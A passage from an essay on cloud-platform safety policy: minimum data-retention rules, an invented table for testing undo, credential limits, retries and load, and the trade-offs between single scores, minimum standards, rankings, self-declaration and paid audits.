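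Laws can also require providers to keep data for a minimum period. The EU's Data Act requires cloud contracts to give customers who switch providers at least 30 days to retrieve their data after the switching period ends. Legislators could require providers to keep deleted data for a shorter period so that customers can reverse mistaken deletions, with an exception for customers who need data erased immediately.

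### A results table for platform safety

No existing score measures what a careless client can do, so providers could publish their own short table. The results below are for an invented database host with its default settings.

| Measure | What the tester does | Example result |
|---|---|---|
| Undo | Runs each destructive operation by every route and tries to restore the data as an ordinary customer | 34 of 40 reversible, the shortest window being 48 hours |
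| Credential limits | Creates the narrowest token for ten common jobs and finds the worst call each one allows | 7 of 10 can't cause a permanent loss outside their job |
| Honest errors | Sends misspelt names and unknown values to operations that select data | 188 of 200 rejected or interpreted correctly |
| Safe retries | Drops replies, delays requests and sends them twice | 27 of 30 operations took effect exactly once |
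| Load | Lets one customer's client retry every error as fast as it can | Other customers' error rate rose from 0.1% to 0.3%, and spending stopped at $520 with a $500 cap |

The provider should also list every failure by name. A customer needs to know whether the six permanent operations include deleting a database or only deleting a saved search. For irreversible operations, such as sending an email, the list should show whether the platform waits for a person's approval.

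The table also needs the test date, the API versions and the customer's plan, with any results from live agents listed separately.

### One number or five?

A single score is easier to use. Most people choosing a cloud host won't study five rows, and a provider's managers may pay more attention to a number they can compare with a competitor's. Jesus and Morrison cite Google's Lighthouse, which scores websites on speed and other qualities and, in their view, has helped spread good practice.

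But an average would give the invented host the wrong incentives. Its first four results are 85%, 70%, 94% and 90%, which average just under 85%. Correcting the 12 dishonest errors would add 1.5 points to the average. Making database deletion reversible might save a customer's business, but it would add only 0.6 points because deletion is one of 40 operations. The host could also improve its undo result by adding many harmless operations that are easy to reverse.

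A minimum standard avoids much of this problem. It could require, for example, that no call made with a token issued for other work can cause a loss the customer can't undo, a rule Railway seems to have lacked. The invented host would fail whatever its average, because three of its ten tokens allow such a loss. A buyer in a hurry could check only whether the platform passed, and an engineer could read the five rows. The standard would have to let customers deliberately turn off a protection, or no provider that offers immediate deletion could pass.

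### Rankings, self-declaration and audits

A public ranking would put more pressure on providers, and publicity seems to work. Railway's staff knew about the gap in its undo window before the PocketOS accident, but Railway closed it only after the accident became news. But a ranking would also exaggerate small differences. If one platform had no permanent losses in 300 live runs and another had one, the first could easily be the less safe. Platforms also do different jobs. An email service can't recall messages the way a storage service can restore files, so comparing their undo results would make little sense. Comparing similar services row by row would be fairer than ranking all services in one list.

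The cheapest approach is for providers to test themselves and publish the results. They know their old endpoints and can run tests that would be unsafe for an outsider to run. But they also have a reason to make their results look good. A provider might omit an embarrassing operation, or count data as recoverable when only its support staff can restore it.

Many of these claims are unusually easy to check, though. Anyone with a throwaway account can delete a volume and try to restore it, or test what a token with narrow permissions can do. A tester can imitate a lost reply by ignoring the real one and resending the request with the same key. If providers published their test scripts, customers and journalists could check much of the table themselves, and a provider that made a false claim would risk being caught.

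Outsiders can't safely test a shared platform by overloading it or stopping one of its servers halfway through a payment, so customers have to trust test results from the provider or an auditor with access to its systems. An auditor can also look for endpoints missing from the public documentation. But the provider usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may not want to lose the work.

A provider could also treat test accounts better than ordinary ones. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, which detected official emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. Testers can make this harder by opening accounts as ordinary customers and not telling the provider which accounts are theirs.

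Cost is the best argument against making outside audits compulsory for every provider. Suppose an annual audit costs $30,000. That is one cent per user for a host with three million users, as Railway had in May, but $30 each for a host with 1,000 customers, some of whom might move to a larger competitor that is no safer. Small providers could instead test their most destructive operations with free, shared scripts and publish the results. Large providers could do the same and also pay for an audit of how they handle retries and load.
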